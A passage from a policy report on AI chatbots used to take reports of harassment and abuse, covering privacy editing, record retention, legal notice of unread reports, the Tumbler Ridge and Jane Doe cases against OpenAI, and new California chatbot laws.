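Li and colleagues tested this with 188 US adults, whom a chatbot interviewed about using AI in job interviews. One group submitted the conversation as it stood, and another could edit it freely. For the third group, software also highlighted personal details and offered to replace each with a label, such as "[NAME1]", or with something vaguer, such as "a college". The table gives the results:

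| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Change in personal details through editing | None | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Personal details per message submitted | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

People who edited alone removed little and sometimes added new details, for example by finishing an answer. Yet they felt about as much in control of their privacy as the people who had AI help. How people felt was a poor indicator of what they had done, as it was for the women in Tokyo who said they felt comfortable with the nurse.

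The AI's suggestions probably explain only part of the gap between the groups. If editing removed 41% of the details and left 0.107 per message, the third group had started with about 0.18, well below the other two. They may have been more careful because they knew beforehand that software would look for personal details, or the difference may be chance. The help was also least effective for the people who needed it most. The quarter of participants who had disclosed the most removed 36% of their details, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the least.

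The differences in quality were not statistically significant, but that result may not carry over to reports of harm. A language model scored each answer for relevance, clarity and specificity. "[NAME1] put his hand on my waist on [TIME2]" might score well and still be useless to an investigator who needs to know which manager and which day. An intake system could offer to hide a friend's surname or a sister's illness, but it should not suggest hiding who caused the harm, or when or where it happened. It should also show the person exactly what each change would remove.

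Editing before submission changes what staff receive, but it doesn't retract text the software has already sent elsewhere. In this experiment, the unedited text had gone to OpenAI during the interview. The service should explain this limit beside the editing button. If a person makes changes after submitting, the record should contain both versions, because staff may already have acted on the first.

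### Deleting the record or keeping the evidence

Deleting a report early protects the person who filed it against thieves, curious staff and some court orders, but it can also destroy her proof that she reported. Suppose the shop worker reports her manager in March, her employer does nothing, and he assaults another woman two years later. If the employer deletes reports after a year, neither woman can use its files to show that it knew. The manager may also need the record, for example to show that a later accusation differs from the first.

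Services can choose among three main ways of handling this conflict:

| Method | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deletion after a set period | Old records piling up until a thief or a court reaches them | May destroy evidence, and lets an organisation outwait a complaint |
| Storage that the reporter controls | Staff reading or keeping more than she wants | She may lose the record, or an abuser may force her to open or delete it |
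| Encryption that the operator can't undo | Theft from the operator and orders to hand over readable text | Nobody can reset a lost passphrase, and staff can't read or sort the reports |

Deleting records after a fixed period is the simplest option, and it removes records that everyone has forgotten. An organisation is less likely to outwait a complaint if the period starts only when a named person closes the case and records the outcome. The organisation must also be able to pause deletion, because US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit. The order that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data left that rule in place.

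With the third method, the person's device scrambles her account using a key derived from a passphrase that the operator never receives. A thief who copies the operator's database gets only scrambled text. The method doesn't help if spyware on her phone reads the words as she types, and a court can still order her to produce her own copy. The method also rules out a chatbot that runs on the operator's servers, since the model has to read what she writes. It therefore suits a private diary, a draft, or a report held until someone else names the same person, but not a report that staff should act on today.

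A service can combine the methods. The shop worker could write a private draft that only she can open, then send a copy that her employer can read. The employer's system could then give her a receipt with the date and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the exact text. Changing even one letter would change the code. If the employer later deleted the report and denied having received it, she could recalculate the hash from her own copy and show that it matches the one on the receipt. This would prove what the employer received, but not that the account is true. The receipt must not be on a phone her abuser can open.

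Backups are hard to edit one report at a time, but encryption can also solve this problem. If the system encrypts each report with its own key and stores the keys separately, deleting a report's key makes every copy of that report unreadable, provided the backups don't also contain the key.

### A retention schedule for a workplace channel

Suppose the shop worker's employer has 400 staff in California. Employees there generally have three years to complain to the state about harassment, and employers must keep personnel records for at least four. The employer could set these periods:

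| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft | 24 hours | She can recover it after a lost connection, but the employer doesn't build up accounts that nobody chose to send. |
| Model supplier's copy | No time at all | The supplier needs the text only to produce the next question. |
| Chatbot firm's copy | Until the employer confirms receipt, and at most 7 days | The firm can resend a report if delivery fails. |
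| Report that nobody has closed | No deletion | The employer can't erase a report by ignoring it. |
| Closed report, with its questions, corrections and any machine summary | 4 years after closing | This covers the time for a state complaint and leaves a year for news of it to arrive. The summary shows what staff relied on. |
| Handling log: times, staff names, decisions and the hash, but not the account | 10 years | It can show whether the employer acted, and exposes much less if someone steals it. |
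| Backups | 35 days | The employer can recover from a failure or an attack, and deleted reports disappear within five weeks. |
| Anything a lawsuit or official investigation may need | Until the case and any appeals end | Deleting it could destroy evidence. A named lawyer reviews each hold every six months so that none lasts by accident. |
| Yearly totals | Indefinitely | They show trends. The employer leaves out groups so small that a number would point to one person. |

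An employer elsewhere would need different retention periods because legal deadlines vary. The employer should show people the main periods before they report, even though the scenario study by Alzughbi and colleagues suggests that long storage will put some of them off. If the shop worker asks for earlier deletion, a caseworker should explain what she would lose and whether the law allows it. If the report has to be kept, the caseworker should offer to restrict access to one or two named readers.

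The employer should also test the schedule before relying on it. Staff can submit an invented report containing an unusual phrase, let it expire, then search for the phrase in the live system, the chatbot firm's system, staff email and a restored backup. The phrase is most likely to turn up in email, because a caseworker who forwards a report creates a copy that the schedule doesn't cover.

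## Deciding who is responsible when no person has read the report

Suppose the shop worker in the earlier example reports a colleague instead of her manager. She submits her account on a Friday evening. The software stores it, sends her a receipt, ranks it as low priority and leaves it in a queue. Three weeks later, the colleague assaults someone else. Did the employer know what the worker had reported, if the report was on its system but no employee had read it?

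The answer can decide whether the employer had a duty to act and whether it owes damages to the second victim. Lawyers say that an organisation has *notice* of something if it has been told about it. It has *actual knowledge* if someone whose knowledge counts as its own is aware of the facts. It has *constructive knowledge* if it would have discovered the facts by taking reasonable care.

US courts usually treat an organisation as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Software is not an employee, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of this area of US law, classes computer programs as tools of whoever uses them. So the employer probably did not gain actual knowledge when the software handled the report. The employer would find it much harder to deny constructive knowledge, because it set up the channel, invited people to use it and could have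 opened the report at any time.

US federal rules make an employer responsible for harassment by a colleague if the employer knew or should have known about it and didn't act promptly. Not having read a report is a poor defence under that rule, because reasonable care requires an employer to at least read complaints. California holds employers responsible for harassment by a supervisor, such as the manager in the original example, whether or not they knew about it.

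US commercial law has a more exact test. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice of something once the person handling a transaction learns of it, or would have learned of it if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on important information, and following them. The code doesn't govern reports of assault, but its test suits them well. An employer has no such routine if its system leaves a report waiting for three weeks without alerting anyone.

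### Rules that assume a human reader

Other rules differ in what starts the duty to act, and so in how they treat an unread report:

| Rule | What starts the duty | Does an unread report count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | The organisation receives a report | Yes, the deadlines are already running |
| EU Digital Services Act, on notices of illegal content | A notice clear enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality | Probably |
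| Title IX, the US law on sex discrimination in education | Certain officials or staff have notice | Open to argument |
| US duty to report child exploitation material | The company has actual knowledge | Open to argument if only software has flagged it |
| Duty to report female genital mutilation in England and Wales | A girl tells a teacher or health professional, or they see physical signs | Probably not until the professional reads it |

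The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires private employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and the environment. Harassment often falls outside the directive, though national laws can cover more. The employer must name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

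Software can send the acknowledgement, so an employer could meet the first deadline and still leave the report unread until June. The employer could not honestly meet the second deadline without reading the report, because feedback means telling the worker what the employer has done or plans to do, and why. The worker can also go to a public authority without waiting for her employer.

Title IX is harder to apply. Under the 2020 regulations, which took effect again when a federal court struck down their replacement in January 2025, a college must respond once its Title IX coordinator, or another official with authority to correct the problem, has notice of sexual harassment. In primary and secondary schools, notice to any employee is enough. Constructive notice alone is not enough. But the regulations let anyone report at any hour by post, telephone or email, as long as the coordinator receives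 the report. If a college's form delivers reports to the coordinator's case system, the college would struggle to argue that she hadn't received one because she hadn't opened it. A student who told only the chatbot on the admissions page would have a weaker argument that the college had notice.

Duties to report child abuse mostly fall on people in named professions. California's list includes teachers, doctors and social workers, while Texas extends the duty to everyone. A chatbot has no profession and can't commit the offence of failing to report. If a child tells a school's chatbot about abuse, the duty may not arise until a teacher reads the conversation, though the child may think she has already told the school.

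The UK has no single duty that covers all child abuse. Teachers and health professionals in England and Wales have had to report female genital mutilation to the police since 2015. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out a wider duty for people in England who work or volunteer with children and learn of sexual abuse. A service in England should check which parts are in force before it decides who reads children's messages. Whether or not the new duty is in force, a school should treat anything a child tells its software as if the child had told the member of staff responsible for child protection.

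A duty that depends on actual knowledge can give an organisation an incentive not to look. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* describes this problem with child exploitation material. US law requires online companies to report the material to a national clearing house once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this incentive for illegal content, because a sufficiently clear notice counts as knowledge of the item it describes, even if nobody at the company has read it.

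### Files that software flagged and nobody opened

Cases about police searches are the closest US courts have come to deciding whether inspection by software counts as inspection by a person. Companies such as Google calculate a short code, called a hash, from each user's file and compare it with the hashes of known child abuse images. If the codes match, the company can send the file to the clearing house without any employee opening it, and the clearing house passes it to the police.

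The police don't need a warrant to repeat a search that a private party has already carried out, but they do need one to search further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images an employee had previously seen, but nobody at Google had opened the attachments before an officer did. The appeals court for the western states held that the officer needed a warrant because opening the files revealed more than Google had learned.

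Two other appeals courts had already decided the opposite in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). In *Miller*, the court reasoned that a hash match makes a file's contents virtually certain, so opening the file reveals almost nothing new. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), a fourth court agreed with *Wilson* about the search but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

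The case for skipping the warrant is much weaker for a flagged conversation than for a matched image. A hash match links a file to one that a person has already seen and judged. When a language model flags a chat as dangerous, nobody has seen that chat or one identical to it, and the model may have misread a joke or a novel. Even a court that followed *Miller* might therefore require a warrant before the police read the chat. A company can largely avoid the warrant question, and catch some false alarms, by having an employee read the chat first.

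These cases concern material that users meant to keep private. Someone who sends a report to a service and asks it to call the police has agreed to let the police see the report, so an intake system will seldom have this problem. But the judges' disagreement also matters for notice, because if a software match counts the same as an employee looking at the material, an organisation will find it harder to claim that it didn't know what its software had found.

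### Decisions that software may not take alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but people can usually still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

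Software that suspended a man because someone had named him in a report would almost certainly fall under this article. Software that closed a woman's report of violence without any person reading it probably would too. Having a person approve whatever the software suggests may not change that. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, and a triage score that caseworkers always follow looks similar.

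Responsibility is harder to assign for the shop worker's report, because nobody rejected it. The software ranked it low, and no employee got that far down the queue. The effect on her is the same as a refusal, but an employer could argue that neither a person nor the software had decided anything. A fixed deadline for reading each report removes this argument, because the ranking then affects only how soon someone reads it.

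### About a dozen readers and no call to the police

Having people read what the software flags doesn't settle who must act on it. In February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to Van Dort, about a dozen employees then reviewed her posts about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

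In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained why the company had not referred the account to the police. Reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". According to the letter, OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today.

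That last claim is easy to make about someone who has since killed eight people. It would mean more if OpenAI tested it by giving reviewers the account unlabelled among many harmless ones. The letter also dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier, so some of it probably came before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone reviewing earlier bans. An organisation that lowers its threshold should apply the new one to recently closed cases, since some may have been wrongly decided under the old one.

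Banning the account also achieved less than it seemed to. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A ban stops a company from hosting a dangerous conversation, but it does not stop the person from acting, and the company may know less about what she is planning.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, the people who had read the conversations lacked the authority to act on them. OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in British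 Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

The province also contends that one call "could have prevented the tragedy". Whether it could have depends on what the police would have found and done eight months before the attack. Outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable, because the conversations remain secret. OpenAI refused to give them to the province. In October it went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

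### The stalking report that OpenAI acknowledged

At Tumbler Ridge, the warning came from software. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint Edelson PC filed in April for a stalking victim, alleges that a warning also came from the victim herself and that her report went unanswered.

On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated Doe's ex-boyfriend's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day "after carefully reviewing" the account. The next day it restored his access and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. He then kept using ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports on Doe's supposed psychological defects, which he sent to her family and business contacts.

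Doe wrote to OpenAI's trust and safety team and its general support address on 13 November. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day she received the acknowledgement described earlier, sent from the support address and signed only "Jomar". She heard nothing more. The man was threatening her by the end of December, and in January the police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

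Some of the complaint's allegations go beyond its evidence. It alleges that a human reviewer restored the account despite conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". Doe knows of that title from a screenshot the account holder sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after he regained access, so the title may not have existed when his access was restored. The email restoring his access also doesn't show that a person made the decision. Doe has not had direct access to his chats and relies partly on emails that he copied to her.

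OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with an acknowledgement from its support address almost five months earlier. "The situation" may mean the man's coming release from custody, which a court ordered on 8 April. Or the company may mean that its support desk had the report but the people with power to suspend accounts did not. In that case, nobody who could act on the report had read it, even if "Jomar" was a person who read all of it.

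Doe's claims include *negligent entrustment*, which traditionally covers cases such as lending a car to someone the owner knows, or should know, is a dangerous driver. Her report matters for this claim because it is evidence of what OpenAI knew. She also wants the court to order changes to the product, including a ban on diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, according to Bloomberg Government.

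On 13 April, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs. The order protected Doe, but it also cut off the man, who was not a party to the case. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) points out that he could not assert his free-speech rights there, and raises the question of whether a court could also order Google to close a person's Gmail account. A company has the same problem when it acts on a report without a court, because it hears from only one side and the accusation could itself be harassment. It can still read the report, look at the account and limit what the user can do while it investigates.

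### Reasons not to report more

After Tumbler Ridge, the obvious demand is that companies report threats to the police more often. Van Dort explains that US law already lets a company disclose a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. But no US law requires the company to report such a threat, and Canadian law is similar. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is uncertain how far this duty covers private chatbot conversations.

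The main drawback of reporting more users to the police is false alarms. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year in which users have described violence, and 10 of these users will go on to attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company refers 4 of the 10 to the police, along with 50 other people. With a looser one, it refers 8 of the 10, along with 1,000 others. The looser threshold finds four more attackers but sends the police to 950 more people who would have hurt nobody, or nearly 240 for each extra attacker. These numbers are invented. O'Leary's letter gives no real ones for either threshold, and a government would need them to judge whether the change was right.

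Many people would accept 240 unnecessary visits to stop a school shooting if each were a polite conversation on the doorstep, but some visits would go worse than that. Van Dort notes OpenAI's concern about police investigating people who may have broken no law, and accepts that a visit can frighten someone and escalate. An abused woman who types that she sometimes wants to kill her husband could find officers at the door while he is at home, and he would then want to know what she had written.

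Reporting can also discourage people from disclosing. In Warner's study, soldiers disclosed far fewer symptoms on official forms than anonymously. If users learn that certain words lead the company to call the police, those with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to the chatbot, and so may the far larger number who only want to talk about a frightening impulse. The company would then lose some of the warnings it lowered its threshold to catch. Nobody appears to have measured what people tell a chatbot before and after such a change, so the number of lost warnings is unknown.

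Van Dort proposes a compromise modelled on the clearing house for child exploitation material. Companies would have to send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the decision away from a company that may fear bad publicity or lawsuits. Users would still lose privacy, since strangers would read their conversations, and the tipline would need enough staff to keep its own reports from going unread. Van Dort also concedes that the proposal might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was unclear.

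A service should ask victims before it reports what they disclose, with the same exceptions as in the university's example notice. If a woman tells a chatbot that her husband hits her, calling the police without her agreement takes the decision away from the person who best knows how he will react. Threats need a different rule, because it makes no sense to wait for a man's consent before reporting that he plans to kill his wife.

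### What the new chatbot laws require

US state lawmakers have so far focused on what chatbots tell users. They introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve enacted laws on companion chatbots, all requiring companies to make reasonable efforts to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require this for threats to harm others or imminent violence.

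*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot without publishing a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a message referring the user to a crisis line, but the law does not require a person to read the conversation. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how many of these messages they issued. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the software missed them.

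SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, adds duties towards children, most of which apply from July 2027. If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a 12-hour limit for telling parents. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has only "as soon as practicable".

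Because a parent may be the danger, the law does not require a company to notify one if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. But if a child has died or seriously harmed herself as a result of the conversations, a separate provision requires the company to notify a parent "if practicable", with no such exception. If a girl cut herself because her father was abusing her, the company could end up notifying him. Lawmakers should extend the exception to cover such cases.

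These crisis duties also apply only to suicide and self-harm. If a child tells a companion chatbot that an adult is abusing her, the law allows the chatbot to give her information about abuse but doesn't require the company to tell anyone. A teacher or other third party will be able to report a risk to the company through a public reporting mechanism. The law sets no deadline for reading these reports and doesn't require the company to reply, so a company could comply and still treat a worried teacher as OpenAI allegedly treated Doe.

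The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a California bill that would have required a human to read some chatbot conversations. When a user first expressed an intention to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would give a warning and a crisis number. If it detected another such statement within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation, chosen a course of action and recorded the reasons. A cable and broadband industry group opposed the bill, arguing that it defined companion chatbots too broadly. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly, but that its author cancelled a final committee hearing in the Senate in June.

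The requirement to record reasons is worth copying, because the record would show who had decided what. The pause is riskier because the bill set no time limit for the review, so a suicidal person could wait hours for the chatbot to reply. Users would also learn that repeating a disclosure ends the conversation, and might then mention suicide only once.

Few of these rules will apply to the systems organisations build to take reports. SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service or a business's operations, and SB 1119 excludes those an employer offers only to its staff. But Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect SB 1119 to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it. The shop worker would therefore have more protection under these laws if she were 17 and confided in ChatGPT than if she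 used her employer's reporting tool.

### Dividing the duties

An organisation that takes reports shouldn't wait for a court to decide whether an unread one counts. It can adopt the strictest answer itself, in a written policy that it knows about a report from the moment its system receives it. This removes any advantage in leaving reports unopened. For the shop worker's employer, the duties could look like this:

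| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Named owner, such as the head of personnel | Makes sure that someone reads every report by the end of the next working day, and records each decision with reasons |
| Deputy | Takes over during absences, and whenever a report names the owner or a friend of the owner |
| Chatbot firm | Delivers every report, keeps proof of delivery and phones the owner if delivery fails |
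| Chief executive | Receives a daily list of overdue reports, without their contents, and must find someone to read them |
| Outside auditor | Checks twice a year that reports, receipts and reading times match |

The owner needs to be a named person, because a shared inbox lets everyone in a department assume that someone else has looked. She also needs the authority to act, including calling the police without asking anyone if she believes somebody's life is in danger. A manager who disagrees should have to object in writing. If OpenAI had worked this way, the dispute over what its reviewers recommended in June 2025 would be easy to settle.

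The deadline for reading a report must run from when the system receives it, not from when the software flags it. Waiting until the next working day is too slow for an emergency, so a service that invites people to report immediate danger needs someone reading reports at all hours. A service that can't afford this should direct people in danger elsewhere before they start typing.

The log of unread reports should show when each arrived, who is due to read it and how late it is. It should leave out the names and details given in the reports, so that the chief executive can see a problem without learning who complained. Opening a report shouldn't remove it from the log. The reader should have to record what she will do next, because a support agent can open a message, send a kind reply and do nothing more.

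An auditor can send in invented reports at random times, including nights and holidays, and see how long staff take to read them. If the auditor sends 40 test reports and staff read them all on time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7.5% (3/40), so the auditor should also check real reports. The simplest way is to compare the receipts the software issued with the reports people read. If there are 200 receipts but only 197 reports with a reader's name, three people believe the employer has heard them, although nobody has read their reports.

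SB 1119 has a useful rule for choosing the auditor, though it applies only if a separate California bill does not take effect. The auditor must come from outside the company, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. Under the law, the full audit reports are confidential and only summaries are public. An employer could at least tell its staff how many reports arrived, how many were read late, and how long the longest delay was. If the audit turns up an unread report, the owner should read it that day, tell the sender how long it went unread, and ask whether she is safe.
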